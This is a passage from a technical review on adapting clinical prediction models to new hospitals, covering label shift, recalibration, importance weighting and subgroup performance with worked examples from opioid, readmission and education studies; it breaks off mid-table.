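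The fall in AUROC needs a separate explanation. Naderalvojoud and colleagues attribute it partly to the higher outcome rate, but pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, as van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Under pure label shift, scores keep the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated within one such group.

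Van Amsterdam expects a change in case mix to affect diagnostic models, where the disease causes the features, differently from prognostic models, where the features come first. A diagnostic model should keep its AUROC but lose calibration, while a well-calibrated prognostic model should stay calibrated but change in AUROC. Data on 342 cardiovascular models fit the predictions about AUROC. The relative change in AUROC at new sites varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, although only 11 of the models were diagnostic.

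The model predicts a future outcome, prolonged opioid use, so a different mix of patients could account for the fall from 0.74 to 0.70. If that were the only change, calibration should have held, but it got clearly worse for some patients. This suggests a compound shift, in which P(y|x) or the way features were recorded also changed. The study examined shifts in outcome rates but not in features, so it cannot separate these causes.

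### Why the overall AUROC is higher than both groups'

At Stanford the model performed equally well across the subgroups. At the VHA, Naderalvojoud and colleagues found several differences:

| Comparison at the VHA | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New to opioids / already exposed | 0.68 / 0.63 |
| Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| Depression / no depression | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Mild / severe comorbidity | 0.71 / 0.69 |

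All four differences are statistically significant, which means little with nearly 400,000 patients. A gap of 0.01 is too small to matter in practice. The gap of 0.05 between patients new to opioids and those already exposed stands out. Exposed patients had at least one opioid prescription between a year and 30 days before surgery, and the others had none.

The overall AUROC of 0.70 is higher than either group's, even though every patient belongs to one of these two groups. This happens because many of the pairs AUROC compares contain one patient from each group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) expresses the overall AUROC as an average over four kinds of pair, weighted by how often each occurs.

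An example with assumed group sizes shows the effect. Let half the VHA patients be exposed, with an outcome rate of 50%, and let the rest have a rate of 18.6%, which gives the observed 34.3% overall. (The 50% is an estimate from the study's net benefit results, explained below.) The within-group AUROCs are the study's, and the two cross-group values are plausible choices:

| Patient with the outcome | Patient without it | Share of pairs | Chance of correct order | Contribution |
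|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | 28% | 0.63 | 0.175 |
| New to opioids | New to opioids | 17% | 0.68 | 0.114 |
| Exposed | New to opioids | 45% | 0.80 | 0.361 |
| New to opioids | Exposed | 10% | 0.49 | 0.051 |
| All pairs | | 100% | | 0.70 |

The third row raises the average because exposed patients generally get higher scores, so the model usually orders these pairs correctly even if it has little other information about the two people. In this example, a model that used only earlier exposure would have an AUROC of 0.67. The overall 0.70 therefore overstates how well the model can show a surgeon which exposed patients are most at risk.

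Overall AUROC can also be lower than the AUROC within every group. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that is perfect within each group but ranks nearly everyone in one group above everyone in another, although the groups have equal outcome rates. With two groups of equal size, its overall AUROC is 0.75. Overall AUROC is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the subgroup figures.

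Cross-group pairs may also affect comparisons between studies. Liao, Hou and colleagues (2026) pooled results for 35 models in *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* and found an average AUROC of 0.81 in cohorts that included previous opioid users and 0.71 in cohorts of patients new to opioids. They call these "two fundamentally distinct predictive tasks", but warn that the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. Some of the difference could arise because mixed cohorts contain cross-group pairs, which are easier to rank.

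### Correcting predictions for a new outcome rate

The model also underestimated risk for exposed patients at the VHA wherever it predicted less than 60%. Exposed patients and patients with depression had the highest outcome rates and the worst calibration. Naderalvojoud and colleagues say the model was generally well calibrated for VHA patients as a whole, but tended to underestimate low risks and overestimate high ones. They did not test correcting the predictions, so the corrections below are worked examples using the study's outcome rates.

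The simplest correction is the odds multiplier for label shift introduced earlier, which follows from Bayes' rule. At either site, the odds of the outcome for a patient with features x are:

odds given x = [P(x|y=1)/P(x|y=0)] × [π/(1 − π)]

The first factor measures how much more typical these features are of people with the outcome than of people without it. Under label shift it is the same at both sites. Dividing the target's equation by the source's therefore cancels it and leaves the ratio of the outcome odds:

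multiplier = [0.343/0.657] ÷ [0.147/0.853] = 0.522/0.172 = 3.03

A Stanford prediction of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.03 gives 0.76, or a probability of 43%. In the same way, 10% becomes 25% and 50% becomes 75%.

This correction needs only one number from the target site, its outcome rate. A hospital that doesn't know its rate can estimate it from its patients' features. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first calibrates the model on held-out source data, then searches for the outcome rate that makes the target site's features most probable. One way to search is to guess a rate, correct every patient's prediction for it, use the average corrected prediction as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. Newer methods such as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026)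 still assume that P(x|y) is the same at both sites.

That assumption is doubtful here because AUROC fell. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same odds correction for diagnoses, where an underlying disease produces the features, but treats predictions of future events as a different problem. The 43% is therefore a rough first estimate of a veteran's risk.

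Multiplying every patient's predicted risk by the same number does not change how patients are ranked, so the overall AUROC stays at exactly 0.70 and the subgroup AUROCs stay the same. A hospital that judged the correction by AUROC would conclude that it had no effect, even though it doubled each patient's predicted risk.

AUROC can also be higher for the subgroup with worse calibration. In Flores and colleagues' example from US intensive care, a mortality score had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for White patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for White patients. The sample was too small for firm conclusions about the full dataset.

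### When groups' outcome rates change by different amounts

A single multiplier is right for a subgroup only if that subgroup's outcome odds changed by the same factor as everyone else's. The study's decision curves suggest that the rate among exposed patients rose from about 20% to about 50%, which multiplies their odds by 4. If half the patients at both sites were exposed, the rate among the others must have risen from 9.4% to 18.6%, a multiplier of only 2.2. The consequences for two patients with the same Stanford prediction of 20% are:

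| Patient | Uncorrected | Common multiplier (3.03) | Group's own multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 20% | 43% | 50% |
| New to opioids | 20% | 43% | 36% |

If label shift holds within each group, the common correction leaves the exposed patient's predicted risk 7 points too low and makes the other patient's predicted risk 7 points too high.

Using each group's own multiplier removes these errors. It keeps patients within a group in the same order, so the groups' AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.68 would not change. It can reorder patients from different groups, however, and so change the overall AUROC. For example, a patient new to opioids with a predicted risk of 25% initially ranks above an exposed patient with 20%. After the correction their risks are 42% and 50%, so the exposed patient ranks higher.

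The drawback is that the hospital needs an outcome rate for every group. If it has followed 50 exposed patients and 25 of them had the outcome, the 95% interval for their rate runs from about 36% to 64%. The multiplier could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 7.1, even if the Stanford rate is known exactly. With 1,000 patients and the same outcome rate, the range narrows to between 3.5 and 4.5. For a small group, a multiplier shared by all groups may well give better predictions than a poorly estimated group-specific one.

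### Recalibrating the intercept and slope

Recalibration uses outcomes from the target site to adjust the predictions, without assuming label shift. The usual version fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of new prediction = a + b × log-odds of old prediction

With b fixed at 1, the hospital estimates only the intercept a, choosing it so that the average prediction matches the observed outcome rate. Adding a to the log-odds also multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, e^a. Under exact label shift, e^a would equal the multiplier derived above, 3.03, so a would be log 3.03, or 1.11.

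Changing the slope b can correct predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. A slope below 1 pulls predictions closer together, which suits the VHA, where the model's low predictions were too low and its high predictions were too high. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, for instance, a prediction of 10% rises to 27% and one of 80% falls to 76%. Changing only the intercept would move both in the same direction. As long as b is positive, the ranking and AUROC are unchanged.

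The hospital would have to wait 180 days after each operation to learn the outcome this model predicts. The slope also takes more data to estimate than the intercept, because it depends on how outcomes differ between low-risk and high-risk patients, not just on the average outcome. Fitting a separate intercept and slope for exposed patients would address the miscalibration in that group, but it requires enough exposed patients at both high and low predicted risk.

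Recalibration does not change AUROC, so a lower AUROC is not in itself a reason to recalibrate. Van Amsterdam adds that a drop in a prognostic model's AUROC may not justify refitting either, because it can mean that more patients have risks near 50%. Bad calibration is a better reason to act, but many developers do not check calibration. Liao and colleagues found calibration results for 22 of their 35 opioid models, and external or later-period validation for only 9. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. The US model tested in Taiwan kept an AUROC of 0.75 but somewhat overestimated risk, whereas the Stanford model underestimated risk for exposed veterans.

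### Estimating group corrections without target outcomes

In *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) propose a way to obtain group-specific corrections when the target site has features but no outcomes. They split the features into x₁, which defines the groups, and x₂, the rest, and assume that P(x₂|y, x₁) is the same at both sites. In the opioid example, exposed patients who go on to prolonged use would need to have similar records at Stanford and the VHA, as would patients in every other combination of group and outcome. The size of each group and its outcome rate can differ between the sites.

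The method then describes how much more common each combination of group and outcome is at the target than at the source:

target frequency / source frequency = exp(α_y + β_y x₁)

This is called exponential tilting. There is one α and one β for people with the outcome (y = 1) and another pair for people without it (y = 0). Dividing the two cases gives the correction to a patient's log-odds:

change in log-odds = (α₁ − α₀) + (β₁ − β₀)x₁

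If x₁ is 1 for exposed patients and 0 for the others, the correction is 0.79 for patients new to opioids and 0.79 + 0.60 for exposed patients. These are the natural logarithms of the multipliers 2.2 and 4 above. Under ordinary label shift the second term would be zero, and under covariate shift both terms would be zero.

Estimation first fits an ordinary risk model to the source data, then chooses the αs and βs so that the source patients, reweighted by the formula, have the same distribution of features as the target patients. The method works only if x₂ affects the risk within the groups. If all exposed patients had the same predicted risk, the target's records could be used to count them but not to estimate how many had the outcome.

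Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the link between group and outcome reversed between the sites. With 500 people at each site, accuracy at the target was 54% for an uncorrected model, 84% for the corrected model, and 85% for a model trained on the target's outcomes. They also used Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which 95% of the water birds in the training data appear against water. On target pictures with a much weaker link between type of bird and background, the correction raised accuracy from 74% to 91%, compared with 94% for a model trained on the target's labels.

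They report no clinical test, and they designed the simulations to satisfy the method's assumption. The opioid data probably would not satisfy it. If the assumption held, AUROC within each group would be the same at both sites, for the reason van Amsterdam gives for whole populations. But Naderalvojoud and colleagues report that performance fell more for exposed patients than for the cohort as a whole.

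### Retraining on veterans' data

Unlike the corrections so far, retraining can improve how the model ranks patients within a group, because it re-estimates the weight of every feature. The model trained on VHA data had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the Stanford model, and most subgroups improved. The Stanford model was therefore missing much of the information in veterans' records, and veterans' outcomes were not inherently harder to predict than those of Stanford's patients. Some of the gain may come from sample size, since the VHA model learned from about 318,000 patients and the Stanford model from about 34,000. Retraining on a VHA sample the size of Stanford's would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of using VHA data.

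Subgroup gaps remained after retraining, both between exposed patients and those new to opioids and between patients with mild comorbidity and the other comorbidity groups. The researchers also report that disparities persisted for Hispanic patients. They suggest training separate models for exposed and unexposed patients, which would let every feature have a different weight in each group.

Switching from the lasso to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did not solve the problem either. When the researchers moved the XGBoost model to the VHA, the gaps by race, diabetes and opioid exposure were similar to the lasso's. The gaps by gender and obesity were larger, and the gaps by depression and ethnicity were smaller.

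### Net benefit and the threshold of 0.5

Whether a prediction is useful depends on what clinicians do with it. Suppose a high predicted risk leads to closer follow-up after surgery. Net benefit weighs the patients who rightly receive it against those who receive it needlessly. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, gives the formula:

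net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The threshold t is the risk at which a clinician would be indifferent between acting and not acting. A clinician with a threshold of 20% accepts four needless follow-ups for each useful one, so each false positive counts for a quarter (0.20/0.80) of a true positive. A model is worth using at that threshold if its net benefit is higher than both the net benefit of treating everyone and zero, the net benefit of treating no one. Naderalvojoud and colleagues use a standardized version, which divides net benefit by the outcome rate so that a perfect model scores 1.

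Treating everyone makes every patient with the outcome a true positive and every other patient a false positive. With an outcome rate of π, its net benefit is

π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

which is zero exactly when t = π. In the study, the point where treating everyone had zero net benefit moved from a threshold of about 0.2 at Stanford to about 0.5 at the VHA for exposed patients. This is where the estimated outcome rates of 20% and 50% used above come from.

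The formula does not support the researchers' reading of 0.5 as the threshold exposed patients needed before the model gave them any net benefit, or as a sign of unequal usefulness. At t = π, treating everyone and treating no one are equally good, so a well-calibrated model adds the most there, and it can also be useful at lower thresholds. The crossing point would move to 0.5 for any model, however good, because it depends only on the proportion of patients who have the outcome. *A multidimensional ODE-based model of Alzheimer's disease progression* also links the crossing point to prevalence, and treats the clinician's threshold as fixed by the harms and benefits of the action. If follow-up is worthwhile at a 20% risk, it remains worthwhile in a hospital where more patients exceed that risk.

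There was also a real loss. For patients overall, the model beat both simple strategies at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 at Stanford and from 0.2 to 0.6 at the VHA. Retraining widened the range to 0.1 to 0.8. For exposed patients, the useful range was narrower and the net benefit lower, as expected with an AUROC of 0.63. Retraining nearly doubled the net benefit for these patients.

Miscalibration can make clinicians apply the wrong threshold without knowing it. If exposed veterans' odds are four times what the Stanford model predicts, a veteran with a true risk of 20% gets a prediction of about 6%. A clinic that offered follow-up at a predicted 20% would not offer it to exposed patients with true risks between 20% and 50%. Either correcting the probabilities or lowering the threshold for exposed patients to about 6% would prevent this.

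## Importance weighting tested on psychiatric readmission at four hospitals

Importance weighting changes how a model learns from the source data, unlike the corrections in the opioid case, which adjusted the probabilities of a finished model. It needs the features of people at the target site but not their outcomes, so a hospital could use it before following up any patients. Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, tested it at four Boston-area hospitals in the same health system and found almost no improvement.

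### Deriving the weights

Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a penalty for each wrong prediction, such as the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. Let L(x) be a model's average loss among people with features x. For a given model, L(x) depends only on P(y|x), so it is the same at any two sites that share P(y|x). The model's average loss at the target site is

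target loss = Σ p_target(x) L(x)

where the sum runs over all combinations of features. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_source(x) gives

target loss = Σ p_source(x) w(x) L(x), with w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x)

The second expression is an average over source patients, each weighted by w(x), so minimizing it on source data is meant to minimize loss at the target. Women make up 48% of the stays at Massachusetts General Hospital and 57% at Brigham and Women's Hospital. If sex were the only feature, training a model at Massachusetts General for use at Brigham would give each woman a weight of 1.19 and each man a weight of 0.82.

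The derivation assumes that P(y|x) is the same at both sites, so the method corrects only for covariate shift. It also assumes that the source includes every kind of patient found at the target, because otherwise p_source(x) is zero for some patients and the ratio is undefined. For example, if nobody at the source is over 75, reweighting younger patients cannot show how risk changes after 75.

With many features, most exact combinations occur once or never, so a hospital cannot calculate the ratio by counting. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use a classifier instead. They pool the records from both sites and fit a model that predicts which site each record came from. If c(x) is the predicted probability that a record with features x came from the target, Bayes' rule gives

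w(x) = [c(x)/(1 − c(x))] × (n_source/n_target)

where n_source and n_target are the numbers of records. The last factor is the same for everyone, so leaving it out does not change which model has the lowest weighted loss.

The Boston data allow a simple check of the weight calculation. Black patients account for 1,522 of 29,845 stays at McLean Hospital (5.1%) and 321 of 1,406 at Brigham (22.8%). In the pooled data, the odds that a Black patient's stay was at Brigham rather than McLean are 321/1,522 = 0.21. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of total stays at McLean to those at Brigham, 29,845/1,406, gives a weight of 4.5. Dividing Brigham's share of stays by Black patients by McLean's gives the same result.

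### Why weighting helps only some models

The standard reference for this method is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) explains Shimodaira's main result, which is that weighting matters when the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of coefficients reproduces the true P(y|x). Fitting such a model trades accuracy for some kinds of people against accuracy for others, and weighting favours the kinds common at the target site. If the model can reproduce P(y|x), weighting corrects nothing and only adds noise.

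Steingrimsson and colleagues show both cases in a simulation. The outcome follows a curve in a single feature, and people at the target tend to have higher values of that feature. The mean squared errors at the target, averaged over 10,000 runs, were:

| Model | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (too simple) | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| Curve (correct form) | 45.8 | 46.2 |

Weighting improved the straight line at the target but raised its error at the source from 34.5 to 43.6. Giving the model the right form helped far more than weighting, but developers rarely know the right form. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that flexible models can need weighting too, for instance when a model that allows only smooth curves is fitted to a risk that jumps at some value.

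The same weights can estimate how a model will perform on target data. The unweighted straight line had an error of 34.5 on source data, which badly understated its target error of 66.3. Weighting the source errors gave an estimate of 66.3 without using any target outcomes. This method works for misspecified models too, but it requires P(y|x) to be the same in the source and target.

### The test at four Boston hospitals

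Ren and colleagues collected records of 52,237 hospital stays by adults with mood or psychotic disorders, though the totals they list for the four hospitals add up to 51,076. Three of the hospitals are general (Massachusetts General, Brigham, and Faulkner), and McLean is psychiatric. The outcome was another inpatient admission within 30 days of discharge, which followed 21% of stays at Faulkner and 43% at Massachusetts General.

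The researchers fitted a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, at each hospital. The features were age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses of psychosis, mood disorder, anxiety and substance use disorder. They cut every training set to 1,053 stays so that larger hospitals would have no advantage. They repeated this with 100 random samples and averaged the results.

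Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

A model with 50% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.62. The average F1 was 0.661 when models were tested at the hospital where they were trained and 0.616 when they were tested at another. F1 depends on the outcome rate, so flagging every patient would score 0.60 at Massachusetts General but 0.35 at Faulkner. This should not affect the comparison of the two averages if each hospital accounts for the same share of tests in both.

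The average F1 of 0.661 is hard to reconcile with such weak models, unless the researchers also counted F1 for patients who were not readmitted or averaged only some of the results. Apart from Massachusetts General, no hospital's own logistic model had an AUROC above 0.6. At an AUROC of 0.6, with an ROC curve of the usual shape and Faulkner's readmission rate, F1 for readmission can reach only about 0.40. The drop of 0.045 is therefore more informative than either average alone.

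Models did not always lose accuracy when moved between hospitals. A random forest trained at McLean had nearly the same AUROC at Massachusetts General as the forest trained there, which reached 0.736.

For each pair of hospitals, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two apart and retrained the models using its odds as weights. Hardly any AUROC or F1 score improved substantially, and some got worse. Adding insurance type and three socioeconomic measures, such as household income, did not visibly change the effect of weighting.

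### The same features predicted different risks

Weights that depend only on x cannot change P(y|x). If 30 of 100 source patients with identical records are readmitted, giving all 100 a weight of four makes that 120 of 400, which is still 30%. If 40% of such patients are readmitted at the target hospital, a model trained on the weighted data will still learn a rate of 30%.

The logistic regressions suggest that this is what happened. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature raises the odds of readmission, and one below 1 means that it lowers them, with the other features held fixed:

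| Feature | Massachusetts General | McLean | Brigham | Faulkner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra day of stay | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.013 | 1.010 |
| Anxiety | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Substance use disorder | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

The estimates for anxiety and substance use disorder at Brigham and Faulkner are too imprecise to distinguish from 1. Length of stay has a statistically significant association with readmission at three hospitals, but not in the same direction at all three. Ten extra days multiply the odds of readmission by 0.981¹⁰ = 0.83 at Massachusetts General and by 1.013¹⁰ = 1.14 at Brigham. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 30%, the longer stay changes it to 26% at Massachusetts General and 33% at Brigham.

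Coefficients can differ between hospitals even when P(y|x) is the same. Ren and colleagues suggest that the true relation between length of stay and readmission at Massachusetts General may be U-shaped, with most stays on the falling side. If all four hospitals shared this curve, a linear model would have a negative slope where stays were short and a positive slope where they were long. That would be covariate shift, and weighting could help. But stays at Massachusetts General and Brigham are about equally long, with medians of 6 and 5 days. A shared curve should therefore give them similar slopes, so outcome shift is the more likely explanation for the difference.

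Some possible causes lie outside the recorded features, so weighting cannot correct them. McLean may treat patients whose illness is more severe or complicated in ways the records do not capture. Hospitals may also apply diagnosis codes differently, which would be measurement shift.

### What weighting does to a small group

Ren and colleagues do not report performance for any subgroup, but we can use their table of patient characteristics to calculate the loss from weighting when a group is rare at the source and common at the target.

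Black patients account for 5.1% of hospital stays at McLean, or about 54 of the 1,053 stays in a training sample. To match Brigham's 22.8%, each of those stays gets a weight of 4.5 and every other stay gets 0.81. The 54 stays then have the influence of about 240, but the model still learns from only 54, and some of these may be from the same person.

If 28% of these patients are readmitted, which is McLean's overall rate, then a rate estimated from 54 patients has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Software that treated the weights as extra patients would calculate a standard error of 3 points, as if there were 240 patients, and make the estimate look twice as precise as it is. The weighting also counts anything unusual about the 54 patients 4.5 times.

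The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an average about as precise as the weighted one:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

The effective sample size equals the actual sample size when all weights are equal. The weights here add up to 1,053, and their squares add up to about 54 × 4.5² + 999 × 0.81², or roughly 1,735. The effective sample size is therefore 1,053²/1,735, or about 640, so weighting on this single distinction reduces precision as much as discarding two-fifths of the sample. Using all five race categories in the table, including missing, lowers the effective sample size to about 570. The study also weighted on age, sex, length of stay and diagnoses, which would almost certainly lower it further.

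Like outcome shift, this loss of precision may help explain why weighting failed. Cutting the training sets made the comparison between hospitals fairer, but it put weighting at a disadvantage. McLean had roughly 22,400 stays available for training, including about 1,140 by Black patients. With the same weights on race, the full set would have had an effective sample size of about 13,600.

The extra influence could still help Black patients at Brigham. The logistic model includes race, so it fits their average risk separately with or without the weights. But it applies the same coefficients for length of stay and for each diagnosis to all patients. If the relation between these predictors and readmission differs by race, weighting moves the shared coefficients towards values that suit Black patients.

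Importance weighting helps only if Black patients with the same records have the same risks at McLean and Brigham, which cannot be determined from the study. Black patients' odds ratio for readmission, compared with White patients, was 0.93 at McLean (95% interval 0.81 to 1.06) and 1.23 at Brigham (0.89 to 1.70).

Weighting can also reduce a small group's influence. A sample of 1,053 Brigham patients includes about 240 Black patients, but weighting the sample to match McLean reduces their influence to that of 54. This is correct for minimizing average loss at McLean, where few patients are Black, but it may make the model worse for those few. Reweighting by subgroup during training, which a later section covers, has a different aim and can raise a group's influence however rare the group is at the target hospital.

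### Clipping and softening the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. Another option is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which moves them all towards 1. A power of 0 gives ordinary training and a power of 1 gives full weighting. Both methods accept some remaining mismatch with the target in return for less noise. Their effects in the McLean example are:

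| Weights | Each Black patient | Each other patient | Black patients' share of influence | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1,053 |
| Clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 6% | 1,050 |
| Power of 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 11% | 980 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 12% | 970 |
| Full | 4.5 | 0.81 | 23% | 640 |

Clipping the weights at 2 recovers most of the lost precision but leaves Black patients with about half the influence they would have in a sample from Brigham. In this example, clipping underweights only Black patients, because they were rare at the source and only they have large weights.

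Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a model can approach its best version faster with clipped weights than with exact ones if the clipping limit is well chosen. The best power also depends on things the developer does not know, such as how badly the model is misspecified. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, therefore fit models with several powers and average them, using the data to set each model's share. When the model is misspecified, their average does about as well in large samples as the best possible mixture of the candidates. The average moves towards the unweighted model when the model is correctly specified.

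### A test on Swedish heart-attack patients

In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) had outcomes from both the source and the target. They gave every target patient a weight of 1 and added the source patients with weights from a classifier, clipped at 1. They were therefore testing whether weighted source data could supplement limited target data.

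The data covered 166,394 patients discharged after a heart attack, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. The researchers created covariate shift by splitting the patients by age. They compared three logistic regressions: one trained on all the data without weights, one trained only on target patients, and one trained with weights. Their main measure was the calibration slope (b in the recalibration formula from the opioid case), which is ideally 1.

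In one scenario, the source and target patients partly overlapped in age, at 18 to 80 and 57 to 103 years. With 20,000 target patients, fewer than the 33,123 that a standard formula required, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, the closest to 1. With enough target patients, the model trained only on them had a slope of 0.95, slightly better than the weighted model's 0.92. The unweighted model trained on all patients had the highest AUROC in both cases, so the benefit of weighting was in calibration.

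In another scenario, the source patients were all over 75 and the target patients were not. The classifier correctly discarded the source data by giving every source patient a weight near zero, so the weighted model performed the same as the one trained on target patients alone. Both had a slope of 0.77 with the small target sample.

These differences are uncertain because a sample of 20,000 includes only about 42 cardiac arrests at the overall rate of 0.21%. The researchers report performance for the target patients as a whole, not for subgroups.

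Elayan and colleagues recommend using their method routinely because it did no harm when there was no shift. Clipping the weights at 1 probably helped, since no source patient could count as more than one person. In the McLean example, however, the same limit would remove nearly all the extra weight given to Black patients.

### A test on students' financial literacy

Weighting did cause harm in an education study. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues, 2025) used Belgian data from the 2015 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Flanders took part in an optional financial-literacy test, but Wallonia did not. The researchers trained BART, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees, on 5,675 Flemish students. They used it to predict the missing scores of 3,976 Walloon students from their family background,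 school and other test results.

Since nobody knows the Walloon students' financial-literacy scores, the researchers tested the method on mathematics and reading, which students in both regions had taken. The typical errors in Wallonia (root mean squared error, in PISA points) were:

| Training | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish students, unweighted | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Flemish students, weighted | 52.4 | 57.9 |
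| Walloon students | 43.4 | 47.6 |

The weighted and unweighted models barely differed for mathematics, but weighting clearly made the reading predictions worse. The classifier easily recognized most Flemish students, so most of them got tiny weights and the model lost much of the information in their data. Trimming extreme weights did not make the weighted model better than the unweighted one.

The two models predicted almost the same average financial literacy score for Wallonia, 517 and 518 points. Individual predictions differed more. The lowest was 159 without weights and 58 with them, which matters because the researchers wanted to identify students with low scores.

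Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues suggest that covariate shift may not be a severe problem here. The small effect of weighting on mathematics is consistent with that, but a flexible model may not need weights even when the shift is large. A model trained on Walloon students had an error in mathematics 8 points lower than the unweighted Flemish model, although it learned from fewer students. Under pure covariate shift, with a flexible model and good overlap, the model trained on the larger Flemish sample should have done about as well. Some outcome or measurement shift between the two school systems is therefore likely, and weighting would not remove it.

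In simulations that kept P(y|x) the same, weighting lowered BART's error only under the strongest of three shifts and raised it under the two milder ones. For the real data, the researchers compare errors across Wallonia as a whole, not by home language, immigration background or other groups.

### When weighting should help

Other clinical tests have had mixed results. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis study in which weighting consistently raised AUROC but did not always improve the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested weighting on models of cancer recurrence after liver surgery, with patients weighted to match the spread of risk in a published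 meta-analysis. Average calibration at other hospitals improved for seven of ten training groups, but the ranking of patients hardly changed.

Bertsimas and colleagues call these "concept weights" and intend them to correct outcome shift. As described, though, each patient's weight depends only on the risk predicted from that patient's features, so the weights cannot change P(y|x) either. They are in effect importance weights based on one summary of the features. They tended to work better than weights that also matched the individual features, which the meta-analysis reported incompletely. Matching a few well-measured quantities may be safer than matching everything.

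Weighting is most promising when the sites differ greatly in their mix of people, the relation between features and outcome is the same at each site, and the model is too simple to capture that relation everywhere. The source also needs enough people who resemble those at the target. A developer can check this before training by calculating the effective sample size, both overall and within each subgroup, since a small subgroup can consist of a few people with very large weights.

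Patient features from the target hospital cannot show on their own whether P(y|x), the probability of readmission given those features, is the same at both sites. If the hospital has some outcome data, it can check, as far as its sample allows, whether patients with the same predicted risk have the same observed risk at both sites. If they do not, those data are better used to recalibrate or retrain the model. The check is least reliable for small groups, so the hospital could miss a difference in one of them. Weighting could then improve the hospital's predictions on average while giving more influence to source patients whose risks differ from those of the same group at the target hospital.

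## A readmission model moved from an academic to a safety-net hospital

A hospital with outcome data from both sites can test which patients a transferred model serves worse, and what changed for them, before it chooses a correction. Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT, a method for this, and tried it on a model that predicts 30-day readmission for heart-failure patients. They trained the model on 22,403 records from an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. They compared the sites using another 7,468 records from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital.

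Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients. If the subgroup had been equally large at both hospitals, accuracy for everyone else would have risen by about half a point.

The average fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because the readmission rate also rose by 6.1 points, from 12.4% to 18.5%. A model that never predicted readmission would have been right for 87.6% of patients at the first hospital and 81.5% at the second, so its accuracy would have fallen by the same amount. Singh and colleagues do not report AUROC or calibration for this model, so it may have ranked patients just as well after the move.

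### Splitting a drop into two parts

Let L_source(x) be the model's average loss among source patients with features x, and L_target(x) the same for target patients. The loss here is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so average loss is the error rate. The change between sites is

target loss − source loss = {E_target[L_source(x)] − E_source[L_source(x)]} + E_target[L_target(x) − L_source(x)]

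where E_source and E_target are averages over the patients at each site. The part in curly brackets is the covariate part. It is the change in error that would result if the mix of patients changed but each kind of patient kept its source error rate. The last term is the outcome part, the change in error among patients with the same features.

For a subgroup A, the formula is the same except that every average covers only members of A:

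change in A = {E_target[L_source(x) | A] − E_source[L_source(x) | A]} + E_target[L_target(x) − L_source(x) | A]

An invented example shows why the subgroup version is useful:

| Patients | Share at source | Share at target | Error at source | Error at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, few emergency visits | 40% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Younger, many visits | 10% | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| Older, few visits | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
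| Older, many visits | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

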